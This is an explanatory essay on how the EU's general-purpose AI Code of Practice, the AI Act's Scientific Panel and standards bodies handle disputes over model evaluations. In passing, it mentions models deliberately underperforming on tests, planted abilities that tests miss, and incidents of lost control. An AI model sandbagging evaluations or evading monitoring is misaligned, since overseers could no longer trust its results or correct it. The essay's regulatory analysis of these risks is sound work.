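Participants disagreed most openly about whether outsiders should test a model before release. Companies argued that there were too few established evaluators and that outside assessment could be unnecessary and onerous. They also feared that it would become a system of prior approval. Others wanted mandatory external testing. The December draft compromised by requiring outside assessors only in certain cases and letting companies reject their conclusions.

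The March draft made external assessment the default. *Key Considerations on the third draft of the GPAI Code of Practice*, a lobbying submission in the German parliament's register, welcomed several improvements but objected that parts of the draft were too complex, went beyond the AI Act or demanded more than the ecosystem was ready for. It warned that such provisions would use up limited risk-management resources without clear benefit.

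The final text, *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models Safety and Security Chapter* by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, keeps external evaluation as the rule but adds an exception. A company may skip external evaluation if it searches early for evaluators, for instance through a public call open for 20 business days, promptly notifies those it identifies, and still cannot appoint a qualified one. It must then account for the extra uncertainty from the missing evaluation when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

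This exception addresses the companies' complaint about a shortage of evaluators, but it also gives them an incentive to search poorly. The company decides what access and terms to offer, and evaluators may decline if these would not let them do proper work. A company that relies on the exception must explain in its report how it met the conditions, so the AI Office could ask who applied and why the company appointed no one.

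The December draft was stricter in one respect, because it required companies to specify in their reports where they disagreed with external evaluators. Under the final chapter, companies supply any available reports from the evaluators, as far as confidentiality allows, and describe whether and how the evaluators' input informed the decision to go ahead. A company could arguably satisfy this by writing that it had considered the findings. The Menaflex case suggests that a regulator would learn more from a direct answer to the evaluators' objections.

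Signatories also promise to give some independent evaluators free access to the model after release, including the version with the fewest safeguards and, where available, the model's written reasoning. The company normally cannot delay publication of the evaluators' findings by more than 30 business days. An evaluator who doubts the company's original results can therefore test the model and publish different results, although people will already be using the model by then.

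### A quality standard instead of a named test

Appendix 3.1 of the final chapter requires "high scientific and technical rigour", which means internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The glossary defines all three much as researchers do. It sets a demanding standard for internal validity, requiring results to be "as accurate as scientifically possible" in the test setting.

The code's wording on reproducibility closely follows *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (2024), a proposal for evaluation standards that cites an older work for its definition. Experts disagree mostly about whether a particular test meets these definitions, not about the definitions themselves.

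The code sets a quality standard, so its drafters did not have to decide whether a virology quiz or a laboratory trial is the right way to assess biological risk. The company chooses the method, and any dispute is then about whether its evidence is good enough to support its conclusion. This resembles the FDA's broad definition of valid scientific evidence, but no AI regulator has decades of past decisions showing how it applies the standard.

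Measure 3.2 adds a list of possible methods, including question sets, agent tasks, red-teaming, uplift studies, simulations and "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately give a harmful trait to study it. Because these are only examples, the list can include methods with different supporters without requiring companies to use any particular one. The methods must be appropriate for the model and the risk, and companies must include some open-ended testing for behaviour they did not expect.

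The glossary also gives examples of how to demonstrate rigour. For internal validity, a company might use large enough samples, keep test questions out of the training data, repeat the test under varied conditions, or report how much human graders agree. These suggestions address many of the faults in published evaluations, but a company does not have to follow all of them.

The code's glossary does not include construct validity, which is whether a test measures what it is meant to measure. A test that did not distinguish deception from flattery could still give accurate and repeatable results. A regulator could object that such a test says little about deception in real use, and so lacks external validity. But the company would not have had to show separately that the test measured deception.

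The final chapter's examples for external validity also cover less than those in the December draft, which mentioned involving experts in the field, eliciting the model's abilities properly and withholding some test questions. The final chapter moves expertise and elicitation into separate rules. The remaining examples are documenting the test environment, how it differs from real conditions and how varied it is. This documentation helps a reviewer find a weakness, but it does not show that the result holds outside the test. A company could carefully record that a language model played the customers in its test and still not know how its agent would perform with people.

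### A requirement that moves with research

The Code sets a standard for elicitation that changes as the field advances. Testers must use techniques that are "at least state-of-the-art" to avoid underrating the model and to reduce the risk that it underperforms on purpose. The glossary defines the state of the art as the forefront of research, governance and technology, going beyond best practice. Best practice is what the companies that develop these models accept as best. If the Code had required only best practice, the companies could have kept the standard low by all making the same modest effort.

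If researchers publish a better elicitation technique in March, a company that tests a model in May has to take it into account, and nobody needs to amend the Code. But with each release, the company and the AI Office may disagree again about what is state of the art. The December draft gave them more guidance by treating elicitation as state of the art if it matched the best known combination of techniques for that model or comparable ones.

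The rule does settle which question the testers should answer. They must be at least as good at elicitation as the people who might misuse the model in the risk scenario. In the earlier example of a model that passed 62 of 100 tasks, this is the security specialist's question, not the auditor's, though the specialist would still need evidence that better elicitation would add ten points. Testers must also match the tools and software that people are expected to use with the model.

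The drafters were more specific about time. Evaluation teams must have enough of it to design, debug, run and analyse their tests, and the chapter gives "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most risks and methods. This figure works rather like a default assumption in chemical regulation. The AI Office can ask a company that allows five days what makes its case unusual, but 20 days is not a strict minimum.

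Outside testers have often had less than 20 days. METR had 10 business days with Claude Mythos 5.1, though that kind of assessment isn't necessarily the one a company relies on under the Code. Some methods would need more than 20 days. The laboratory work in the trial by Hong and colleagues took about 40 days, before any analysis.

### A margin for error

Measure 4.1 requires a company to define measurable tiers of risk in terms of what a model can do, with at least one tier above any the model has reached. When the company decides whether a risk is acceptable, it must include a safety margin that allows for weak elicitation, the past accuracy of similar assessments, improvements to the model after testing, and people getting around safeguards.

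A margin lets people act before they agree on the size of an error, as long as they agree that the error is probably smaller than the margin. Suppose again that a company's limit is a pass rate of 70% and its model scores 62%. A margin of 5 points lowers the highest acceptable score to 65%, so the model's score is acceptable. A margin of 10 points lowers it to 60%, so the company has to add safeguards or hold the model back.

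The Code does not say how large the margin should be, so the dispute becomes about its size. The reference to past accuracy could make that dispute easier to settle. For example, the company might look back at ten earlier models and find that later, better tests raised their scores by 4 points on average and by 9 at most. Adding the average increase to the new model's 62% would give 66%, which is below the limit, while adding the largest would give 71%, which is above it. Two experts could accept all these figures and still disagree about which increase to add, because one is more worried about missing a dangerous model.

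In the March draft, the chairs asked for numerical margins where possible and acknowledged that the practice was still developing. The final chapter does not include that preference. In March the chairs also stopped requiring companies to define their tiers on a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories", because the requirement conflicted with the freedom to define tiers in different ways. Two companies could therefore place the same model in different tiers and both follow the Code.

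### The exemption for "similarly safe or safer" models

Repeating every test for a slightly modified model would waste testers' time. The March draft therefore introduced an exemption for "safely derived models", such as a compressed or further trained version of a model that had already passed the Code's risk assessment. The chairs wrote that too broad a definition of similar models could "open a big loop-hole", and asked for critical feedback.

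The final version is broader. The new model no longer has to derive directly from the earlier one, and the earlier model, now called the "safe reference model", does not need to have gone through the Code's assessment if it was on the market before the chapter appeared. The company must still know enough about the reference model and have no other reasonable grounds to consider its risks unacceptable.

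To qualify, the new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant "light-weight" benchmarks, apart from a negligible margin of error. Companies may also disregard minor increases in capability that do not materially increase the risk. The model does not qualify if the company foresees a materially different way for it to cause harm, or knows of any difference in its design, tendencies or safeguards that could materially increase the risk. Companies must leave a wide enough margin for measurement error and missing information.

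If a model qualifies for a given risk, the company does not need an external evaluation for that risk before release, or to offer outside evaluators free access afterwards. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the company can also skip the usual six-monthly update of its report. An error in the comparison could therefore let the company skip some of the checks most likely to reveal it.

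A reasonable scientific argument supports comparing models in this way. As in the ImageNet case, a benchmark may rank models reliably, and so show that one is no more capable than another, even if it cannot show how dangerous either is.

But the comparison works only if the benchmark can detect the relevant difference. If two models both score 98% on an easy test, one may still be much more capable than the other. A model that deliberately underperforms would look safer than it is. Judging by the analysis of benchmark questions that Caban cites, there may be hardly any public benchmarks for loss of control. The December draft gave saturated benchmarks, on which the best models already score near the maximum, as an example of methods that are not state of the art. The final chapter requires state-of-the-art benchmarks for this comparison but no longer gives that example.

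The allowance for minor increases also creates a risk of "predicate creep", as in the Menaflex case. The chapter limits this risk by requiring newer reference models to have completed the full risk assessment, but it does not make clear whether a model that used the exemption meets that requirement. If a reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or carry out the parts of the assessment it skipped.

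### What companies have to explain

A company records many of these choices in its Model Report, which it gives the AI Office by the time it releases a model. If the AI Office believes the company is acting in good faith, the company may supply an interim report first and the full one up to 15 business days after release. In the report, the company must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable, describe its safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which its reasoning would no longer hold. It also keeps a record of why it chose a particular best practice, state-of-the-art method or newer approach, in case the AI Office asks.

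When companies must justify their claims, the scientific disagreement remains, but reviewers can see what it is about. If a company writes that a model is safe because novices cannot complete laboratory work with its help, a reviewer knows to look for evidence about novices, and new evidence about trained biologists would not contradict the claim. The AI Office also sees more than the public does, because it receives the report without redactions, except where national security law requires them.

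The report must include the results of all evaluations relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the company ran and scored them. For each evaluation, it must also include at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs. Samwald and colleagues say these samples are meant to help others interpret the results independently. A reader might notice, for example, that the grading program counted the model's refusal to answer as inability.

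Five random samples will probably reveal a common fault but miss a rare one. If a fault affects 30% of the answers, the chance that at least one of the five shows it is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. If it affects 5%, the chance is about 23%, and a reviewer would need 59 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. The AI Office can ask for a sufficiently large number of further samples, so it can use the first five to decide where to look more closely.

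The Code also requires companies to update the report if they have reasonable grounds to think its justification no longer holds, for instance because new research has undermined the external validity of a test or produced much better methods.

### Vague terms or outdated tests

This text gives companies limited help in predicting whether their tests will satisfy the AI Office. The chapter repeatedly uses the word "appropriate", which the glossary defines as suitable and necessary for assessing or reducing the risk, but experts who disagree about how much access testers need will also disagree about how much is necessary. The company chooses the tests, defines the tiers and sets the margin, and it has a commercial interest in each choice.

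In their defence, the drafters argued that a detailed list would soon be wrong. They wanted a "future-proof" Code and preferred to refer to sources that change, such as incident databases, consensus standards and guidance from the AI Office. They made the same argument about safeguards in December, warning that a fixed set could become outdated or even counterproductive.

Later events support the argument against requiring specific tests. If the Code had made METR's time-horizon tasks compulsory in 2025, companies would now have to run a test that no longer gives precise results for their best models.

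This is a good argument against fixing a list of approved tests in the Code, but a weaker one against giving any specific guidance. The December draft would have let the AI Office list methods that were not rigorous enough. Such a list would be easier to maintain than a list of approved tests, because a flawed method usually stays flawed as models improve. The final chapter has no such list, although companies must read the chapter together with any guidance the AI Office issues.

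The chairs did not regard the Code as sufficient on its own. In their statement on publication, which appears in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they wrote that they had faced difficult trade-offs and challenging legal constraints. They recommended regular reviews, perhaps every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases and continuous guidance from the AI Office.

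They also wanted the AI Office's safety unit to grow to 100 staff, and worried that following developments at the frontier was "nobody's job" there. This matters for the reference to the state of the art, because a regulator that doesn't follow the research has to rely on the company's account of the best methods.

### RAND's attempt to supply the detail

RAND, a nonprofit research organisation, tried to fill in some of the missing detail before the Code was finished. Its *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations*, published on 1 May 2025, collects practices that may promote internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. It draws on machine learning, statistics, psychology, economics, biology and other fields, and groups its suggestions by the stages of designing, implementing, running and documenting a test.

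Some of the suggestions are specific to uplift studies and benchmarks, while others could apply to many kinds of evaluation. RAND wrote them for companies covered by the AI Act, outside evaluators, researchers and the policymakers who have to judge whether an evaluation is rigorous. Policymakers may benefit most, because an official who doubts an uplift study can compare it with the published practices and ask about each omission, instead of arguing about rigour in general terms.

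RAND called the suggestions preliminary, and they have no legal force, so a company can depart from them without breaching the Code. The philanthropic funders included Open Philanthropy and Jaan Tallinn, both known for supporting work on AI safety, so a company might question whether the suggestions reflect a neutral consensus. Still, the suggestions are closer to usable instructions than the Code's glossary is, and officials could adopt individual practices in guidance or pass them to the bodies now working on formal standards.

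METR (2025) provides a template for the safety framework that signatories must write. It has sections on selecting suitable evaluations, conducting them rigorously and dealing with similarly safe models, and it combines example wording with placeholders. METR notes that the template does not necessarily represent its view of an ideal framework.

### Who signed

The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to demonstrate compliance. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies that signed the full Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the Safety and Security chapter. Meta and the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba are not on the list.

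The number of signatories is a poor guide to how many companies follow the evaluation rules, because the Safety and Security chapter matters only to developers of the most capable models. The chairs assumed there would be about 5 to 15 such developers when they wrote it. Many of the other signatories make smaller or more specialised models. Signatories have also set up a taskforce, chaired by the AI Office, to help them apply the Code consistently. They could use it to settle what a term like "state of the art" requires before a dispute arises over a particular model.

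Signing the code does not prove that a company has met its duties under the Act, and according to the chapter, even following the chapter is not conclusive evidence. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties for new models since 2 August 2026, a year after they took effect, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). Companies have until 2 August 2027 to bring older models into line.

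Companies have no deadline for joining the code, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025). A company that doesn't join can propose its own definition of a rigorous evaluation, but it must then persuade the Commission to accept both the definition and the results.

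## Who advises AI regulators when experts disagree?

If a company proposes its own definition of a rigorous evaluation, the AI Office has to judge it, and the Office's staff may not include a specialist in that kind of test. The AI Act therefore created the Scientific Panel, up to 60 independent experts who advise the AI Office and national authorities. The Panel can also send the AI Office a "qualified alert", a formal, reasoned warning about a general-purpose model, without being asked. Its members will sometimes disagree about such a warning, so it matters how they vote and how the Panel handles the minority's reasons.

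### Members and independence

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025) sets out the detailed rules. Experts serve renewable two-year terms in a personal capacity. At least four fifths must be nationals of EU countries, Iceland, Liechtenstein or Norway, with no more than three from any one of those countries. The European Commission's list shows 60 current members, of whom 49 are nationals of those countries.

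Panel members may not work for a company that provides AI systems or models, or have a contract with one that could affect their independence. They must declare other interests, including relevant circumstances of close family members, and the Commission publishes the declarations. People could disagree about which contracts "could affect" independence, such as the access agreement an outside evaluator may sign to test an unreleased model. A strict reading would exclude some of the people with the most experience of testing closed models, while a loose one could let companies influence the Panel through the access they grant.

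The Panel includes Yoshua Bengio and Matthias Samwald, who helped lead the drafting of the Code of Practice. They can explain what the drafters meant by a term like "state of the art", but they may be slower than others to conclude that a rule they wrote does not work.

### Requests, alerts and the votes they need

The Panel's sixty members are too many to write an opinion together, so the Commission, after consulting the Panel's Chair, may appoint a rapporteur to lead each task and two contributors to help. Members can also decide to prepare an alert on their own initiative, but this work is unpaid because the Commission pays rapporteurs and contributors only for tasks the AI Office has requested.

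| Action | Support required | With 60 members |
|---|---|---|
| Ask for a hearing with stakeholders | Three members, and the Chair's agreement | 3 |
| Ask the Commission to demand information from a company | One third of members | 20 |
| Send a qualified alert | Simple majority of members | 31 |
| Adopt rules of procedure | Simple majority of members, and the Secretariat's agreement | 31 |

To obtain a company's documents, a rapporteur needs the backing of 20 members. The rapporteur must also show that the task cannot go ahead without the documents and that the request covers no more than necessary. The AI Office then weighs the request against the company's interest in protecting trade secrets. If it refuses, it must give the Panel reasons.

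In *Submission to the European Commission on the establishment of the Scientific Panel*, Shrishak, a senior fellow at the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, asked the Commission to delete the draft regulation's references to trade secrets, noting that Panel members already have a duty of professional secrecy. The Commission kept the references and also restricted access to the documents to the rapporteur and the two contributors, for a limited time.

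This restriction makes it harder to issue an alert that the documents support, because the three people who have read them need at least 28 more votes from members who have not. Suppose a company's records show that its test failed to detect an ability that engineers had planted in a copy of the model. That would be a strong reason to distrust a low score on that test, but the rapporteur would have to persuade colleagues without showing them the records.

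According to *The Scientific Panel of Independent Experts* (2026), an overview on the Future of Life Institute's website artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Panel can issue an alert if it has "reason to suspect" that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk category, which would bring it under Article 55. The alert must explain why the Panel suspects a problem. It can lead the Commission to demand documents, evaluate the model itself or require the company to act.

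The AI Office has two weeks to decide whether to act on a request or an alert, and any investigation comes afterwards. The two weeks start only when the submission is complete, and the AI Office can ask for more information at any time before it decides. If it asks on day 13 and the Panel takes ten days to reply, a decision could come 37 days after the Panel first wrote.

If the AI Office decides not to act on an alert, it closes the alert. The regulation does not require the office to explain why, although the office must explain a refusal to request documents. This is odd, because an alert needs more votes than a document request and concerns a more serious matter.

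### What a majority vote does to a minority view

An alert needs the support of a majority of all members, not just of those who vote, so being absent or abstaining has the same effect as voting against. If 40 members take part, 31 of them (about 78%) must support the alert, and if only 30 take part, it cannot pass.

Whether an alert passes could depend on how the Panel counts members who do not vote. The regulation requires the Panel's rules to cover a "silence procedure", in which people who do not reply by a deadline normally count as agreeing. The European Artificial Intelligence Board (2024) adopted such a rule for its written votes. Suppose 14 Panel members support an alert, 10 oppose it and 36 do not answer. The alert would fail with 14 votes in an ordinary vote but pass with 50 under the Board's rule. The regulation does not specify whether silence can count towards the majority for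 an alert, so the Panel's own rules may decide close cases.

A good mathematical argument for majority votes is that a large group of moderately reliable people can be much more reliable than any one of them. If each of 60 members has a 60% chance of reaching the right answer, independently of the others, the chance that at least 31 are right is about 93%.

The argument depends on the members making independent errors, and on each being right more often than not. Panel members who all read the same summary of a company's tests may all make the same mistake. The Commission also chose members with different specialities, which suits a panel with broad duties, but few of them will know any one test well. For example, if 10 of the panel's 12 specialists in biological risk think a company's test could not have detected a dangerous ability, but only 20 of the other 48 members agree, the alert gets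 30 votes and fails by one.

Specialists can be wrong, and they may overrate the risks they study. But the AI Office cannot tell from the final count whether that happened here, because the count does not show which members had relevant knowledge or whether anyone answered their argument.

Votes also discard information about probability. Suppose members support an alert only if they think a serious risk is more likely than not. In one case, 25 members put the probability at 60% and 35 put it at 5%. In another, 31 members put it at 54% and 29 put it at zero. The average is about 28% in both cases, but the alert fails in the first and passes in the second. The legal condition, "reason to suspect", does not specify a probability. One member might think 20% is enough for a warning about a pandemic while another waits for 50%, so they could vote differently even if they agreed about the evidence.

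A minority that loses such a vote still has options. Twenty members are enough to request documents, so a group too small to send an alert can look for evidence that would persuade others. Three members can ask for a public hearing. The AI Office can also investigate without an alert, so a member with a strong argument might persuade its staff directly. This is quick but may leave no public record of the argument.

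### Whether the Panel records dissent

The regulation requires the Panel to adopt rules of procedure, and the Secretariat to publish them. The European Commission's page on the Panel, last updated on 5 November 2026, has the members' names, biographies and declarations, but no rules of procedure and no opinions. The Panel may have adopted rules that the page does not mention. It is unclear from the public record whether a member who disagrees with an opinion can have that disagreement written down.

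The regulation itself does not mention minority opinions. The Secretariat must publish the Panel's opinions and recommendations unless doing so would reveal confidential business information, trade secrets or the EU's strategic interests. The list of documents to publish does not explicitly include qualified alerts.

The European Commission's more general *Horizontal rules on the creation and operation of Commission expert groups* (2016) might fill the gap. Under these rules, expert groups adopt opinions by consensus where they can and otherwise by a simple majority of members. Members who voted against an opinion or abstained have the right to attach a document summarising their reasons.

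It is uncertain whether this right extends to the Scientific Panel. The 2016 rules also cover similar advisory bodies that EU lawmakers set up and the Commission administers, and the Panel seems to fit that description. The AI Board cited the standard rules for expert groups when it wrote its own rules. But specific provisions in the law that creates a body override the 2016 rules, and the Panel has a formal power to issue alerts, which ordinary expert groups lack.

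Even if the right does apply, it protects only some dissenters. A member who opposes an opinion can attach reasons to it only if the Panel adopts it. If 25 members support an alert and 35 do not, the Panel adopts nothing, so the 25 have no document to attach their reasons to. Members who think a model is dangerous are therefore the dissenters most likely to have their views go unrecorded.

Minutes could preserve experts' arguments. The European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, asked the Commission to make expert groups' minutes record members' positions, so that people could find out whose views influenced the Commission. The Commission instead required "meaningful and complete" minutes and chose not to mention individual positions in the requirement. Officials might still record those positions, but they could also write only that members exchanged views.

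### The Panel's first six months

The European Commission appointed the Panel on 1 June 2026, as it announced in *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026). Applications had closed on 14 September 2025, so selection took more than eight months. The members then had two months before the Commission could begin enforcing the rules on general-purpose models. The members nominated Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh as Chair and Nicolas Moës as Vice-Chair.

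On 9 October the Panel held a special meeting with Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president responsible for technology, about incidents in which companies had lost control of models. Members also discussed whether people can still monitor what new models are doing. Another topic was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors, which overlaps with the dispute between METR and Anthropic.

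After that meeting, the Panel contributed questions to the AI Office's requests for information to OpenAI and Anthropic. The European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting* describes the questions as part of the AI Office's own requests and does not mention a vote by a third of the members, so the Panel seems to have influenced its first enforcement case through ordinary advice. This is faster than the formal procedure, and a member with an unusual concern may find it easier to add a question than to win 31 votes. However, outsiders cannot tell which questions came from the Panel or whether the AI Office left any out.

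On 23 November the members met in person for the first time. AI Office staff told them about the first enforcement actions and the subjects on which the office needed scientific advice. In the afternoon, the members discussed what their initial work should cover in areas including evaluations, cyber risk, harmful manipulation, loss of control, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

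Nearly six months after its appointment, the Panel was still planning its work on evaluations. That is not long for 60 part-time advisers who also had to deal with an emergency. The Commission's accounts mention no qualified alert and no published opinion on a disputed test, so nobody has yet seen how the Panel handles a serious scientific disagreement among its members.

### Stakeholders and international panels

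The AI Act separates independent scientists from people who represent an interest, and gives the second group seats on the Advisory Forum. The forum advises the Commission and the AI Board on the whole Act. According to the European Commission's *AI Advisory Forum*, the forum's 174 members come from civil society, academia and industry, and the Commission chose them from more than 700 applications. The EU's fundamental rights and cybersecurity agencies have permanent seats, as do three European standards bodies.

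The Forum openly acknowledges that its members want different things. On 16 November 2026, it elected one co-chair for commercial views, from the Portuguese company Starkdata, and one for non-commercial views, from the Center for Democracy and Technology Europe, according to the European Commission's *The AI Act Advisory Forum holds its second meeting*. It also adopted its rules of procedure that day.

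ECNL's *Four things to know about the EU AI Act Advisory Forum* (2026) criticises the balance of the Forum's membership. ECNL, a civil-society organisation with a colleague on the Forum, counts 36 members that represent registered non-profits, or about 21%. That only roughly measures who speaks for the public, since a trade association can be a non-profit and an academic may care about rights. ECNL's complaint about timing is harder to dispute. The Commission did not appoint the Forum until June 2026, so stakeholders had no formal body for advising on the EU's amendments to the AI Act during most of the negotiations.

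The Forum is better suited to arguments about how much risk is acceptable than to arguments about measurement. If two members disagree about whether a 5% chance of missing a dangerous model is tolerable, it helps to know that one represents developers and the other represents people the model might harm. Knowing this is of little help in deciding whether a confidence interval is correct. Many disputes about tests involve both kinds of argument, and neither the Panel nor the Forum is responsible for separating them.

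The chairs of the two bodies have begun to meet, first at the Forum's November meeting and again two days later at the AI Board, according to Uuk (2026) in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*. At that second meeting, the Board also endorsed its new rules of procedure, which include an elected chair who serves for two years.

International panels summarise research for many governments and do not advise on particular companies. The International AI Safety Report, which Bengio chairs, describes disagreements openly. Its first full edition, in January 2025, reported that some experts considered a future loss of control over AI implausible, some expected it, and others thought it fairly unlikely but serious enough to deserve attention.

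This way of writing preserves minority views that a vote would remove. A regulator who reads the report learns the range of expert opinion and can look up the arguments. But a phrase like "some experts" could mean three people or three hundred, and it doesn't show whether they have studied the question closely. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it can leave a disagreement open, which an official with a deadline cannot do.

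The United Nations has set up a separate Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, with 40 members, to summarise the evidence for governments. *News, Publications and Consultations from the Past Week*, a bulletin from the German internet industry association eco, reported the launch of the panel and of a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Like the International AI Safety Report, the UN panel has no power to start a case against a company. Its summaries could still help the EU's Scientific Panel by showing which disputes are common among researchers worldwide and which are limited to one company's test.

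### Evidence from public comments

Regulators can also hear from experts they did not choose. US federal agencies normally publish a proposed rule and invite anyone to comment, and they must consider the comments before they finalize the rule. Some scholars fear that AI companies could use this process to overwhelm officials with technical material that only the companies can produce, a strategy known as "information capture".

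*Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this idea using comments on 40 proposed rules and requests for information about AI from ten agencies. The researchers removed mass campaigns and attachments shorter than two pages, which left 2,664 comments, and used a language model to extract the sources that commenters cited.

Businesses cited less than most other organisations. A business comment of typical length contained about four citations, while a university comment of the same length contained nearly ten. Universities cited research articles at about eight times the rate of businesses. Trade associations, which often represent the same businesses, cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate. Companies may therefore leave the more formal arguments to their associations.

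These figures count citations and do not measure the quality of the evidence. A company that described its own unpublished test in detail would score zero, although a regulator might find that description more useful than ten references to published work. About a fifth of the citations the model found also did not match those people had marked by hand. A low citation count is weak evidence of a company's motives, though Tran and colleagues suggest that companies' calls for evidence-based policy may be a delaying tactic.

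About 42% of the research citations were to preprints, papers that had not yet been peer reviewed when the comment arrived. This share did not differ reliably between types of commenter once the researchers adjusted for differences among organisations. Regulators who ignored preprints would therefore miss a large part of the evidence cited by every type of commenter. They would probably also miss the newest evidence, in a field where models change within months.

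Just over half of the organisations cited their own work at least once, and 38 of the 779 organisations and individuals accounted for about 55% of all such citations. Universities' own papers made up 40% of the research articles they cited, compared with 16% for businesses, although Tran and colleagues write in their discussion that businesses most often refer to their own research. When businesses did cite their own papers, 64% were preprints, compared with 38.5% for universities. A regulator has more reason to ask for the underlying data when a company cites its own unreviewed paper, because no independent author or reviewer has checked the result.

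Open comments bring in views that a small panel might miss, but each commenter selects evidence for a purpose. Tran and colleagues mention earlier research which found that only 5% of the scientific papers cited by US congressional committees and think tanks appeared in documents from both political sides. Officials who simply compare two opposing comments may find that they discuss few of the same studies. A panel can help by reading both sets of studies and identifying the result on which the disagreement depends.

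### Consensus statements and published dissent

A regulator with a deadline has good reasons to want a single answer from its advisers. If the Panel sent an alert with 31 votes and published 29 objections, the company concerned would quote the objections. Seeking consensus also makes members respond to one another, whereas a majority can win a vote without responding to the minority. Both the AI Board and ordinary Commission expert groups try to reach consensus first.

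But consensus gives every member some power to weaken the text. In the earlier example, an auditor, a statistician and a security specialist reached different conclusions about a model that passed 62 of 100 tasks against a threshold of 70%. All three could sign a statement that the model "performs near the threshold", but an official would learn almost nothing from it. Three short opinions would be more useful because they would show that the experts had assessed different things.

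Published dissent also helps later reviewers. FDA managers followed an outside panel's advice on the Menaflex knee implant without answering their own reviewers' objections, and investigators later struggled to work out why. EU food-safety officials who cannot resolve a disagreement with another agency must now explain the reasons publicly. The regulation that established the AI Act's Scientific Panel imposes no comparable duty on it.

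Dissent can also cause problems. One weak objection can look as important as the opinion of 59 people, and a company may use it to suggest that the science is unsettled. Tran and colleagues cite a study of US tobacco rules in which opponents relied more than supporters on sources that were not peer reviewed or had conflicts of interest. Companies may also lobby experts whose names appear beside their votes, but readers cannot check a dissenter's declaration of interests if the dissenter is not named.

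Some of these drawbacks depend on what a dissenter has to write. The Panel could require each dissent to name the disputed step in the argument, cite the evidence and state what result would change the dissenter's mind. A biologist might write that a low score for a company's model is uninformative because the testers never checked that the test could detect the ability, and that a successful check would remove the objection. The majority would then have something specific to answer. A member who only felt uneasy about the model would struggle to meet these requirements. This would discourage frivolous dissents, though it might also suppress a sound intuition that nobody has yet managed to test.

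On balance, the case for recording dissent is stronger for the Panel than for a body that must make the decision. The Panel only advises, so its members can disagree in writing while the AI Office still makes one decision on time. Members' reasons matter more than how many hold each view, because the official has to judge whether a minority of specialists has found a real fault.

The Panel could make most of these changes itself, since the regulation allows it to add more specific procedures for alerts. It could, for example, send the AI Office the reasons behind any proposed alert that gets at least 20 votes, which is already enough to request documents. But the Secretariat, which the AI Office helps to run, must propose and agree to any rules the Panel adopts. The AI Office can therefore influence how much of the Panel's disagreement it receives in writing.

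## Can standards bodies settle what counts as a good evaluation?

The Scientific Panel deals with one model or one question at a time, and its advice does not bind the AI Office. A standard would apply to every company that chose to follow it, and the AI Office would have to presume that those companies meet the duties the standard covers. Standards bodies could therefore settle some disputes about evaluations before a model's release depends on the outcome. But they work by consensus, which is hard to reach while experts disagree, and the European bodies have not yet written a standard for general-purpose models.

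### How a standard is made

The AI Act's standards come from CEN and CENELEC, two private organisations whose members are Europe's national standards bodies. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Standard Setting*, the process starts with a request from the European Commission. A committee of experts then writes a draft, the national bodies collect comments on it (a stage called the enquiry), and the members hold a formal vote. The Commission reviews the finished text and, if satisfied, cites it in the EU's Official Journal, which gives the standard legal effect under the Act.

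The first AI Act standard to complete this process was EN 18286, on quality management systems, the internal rules by which a company controls and documents its work. The public draft, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), went to the national members in October 2025. Their vote closed on 11 June 2026, and Digital Policy Alert dates the adoption to 12 July and the Commission's citation to 14 October. The standard took about a year to get from public draft to legal effect, which came more than five years after CEN and CENELEC set up the responsible committee, JTC 21, in June 2021.

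### What consensus does to a scientific dispute

In standards work, consensus means general agreement, with no sustained opposition from any major interest group on an important point. It does not require unanimity. An expert who loses an argument may accept the draft with reservations, which will not appear in the published standard. If a major group keeps objecting, the committee has to change the text, narrow its scope or wait.

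Suppose a committee has to decide how companies should treat the model that passed 62 of 100 tasks when the limit was 70%. The auditor wants to use the measured rate, the statistician wants to use the upper end of the interval, and the security specialist wants to add ten points for weak testing. If none of them changes position, the committee cannot choose a figure. But they could probably all accept a rule requiring companies to report the pass rate, the interval, and the testers' time and tools. A regulator could then apply any of the three approaches to the same report.

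The committee might also agree that companies must make an "appropriate" correction. This would end the opposition without settling the scientific disagreement, and the European Commission would have grounds to refuse it. In a reply to the European Ombudsman, the Commission said it checks whether a standard's wording is clear enough to leave no room for arbitrary choices, and whether its tests are reproducible and let companies demonstrate compliance in an objectively verifiable way. Vague wording is often the easiest to agree on, so a committee divided on the science may agree on a text that the Commission won't cite. The Code of Practice, which uses "appropriate" throughout, did not have to pass this check.

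Under another item on the checklist, requirements should concern the design and properties of the product, not the competence or resources of the company. This could cause trouble for a standard on evaluations, because the quality of an evaluation depends partly on the testers' skill, time and computing power. A draft that required 20 business days of testing by qualified specialists might therefore fail the check. The Commission evidently does not apply this item rigidly, since EN 18286 is about how a company organises its work. Still, anyone drafting a standard on evaluations would do well to ask the Commission about it early.

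### The presumption and the fallback

Under Article 40 of the AI Act, a company that follows a cited standard is presumed to comply with the Act, as far as the standard covers the duty in question. The AI Office can ask a company that designed its own evaluation to show that the method is good enough, but if the company followed a cited standard, the Office has to explain why that was not enough in this case. *European AI Standards* (Kilian, Jäck and Ebel, 2025), a study based on interviews with 23 European organisations that develop AI, calls harmonised standards the cornerstone of efficient compliance with the Act.

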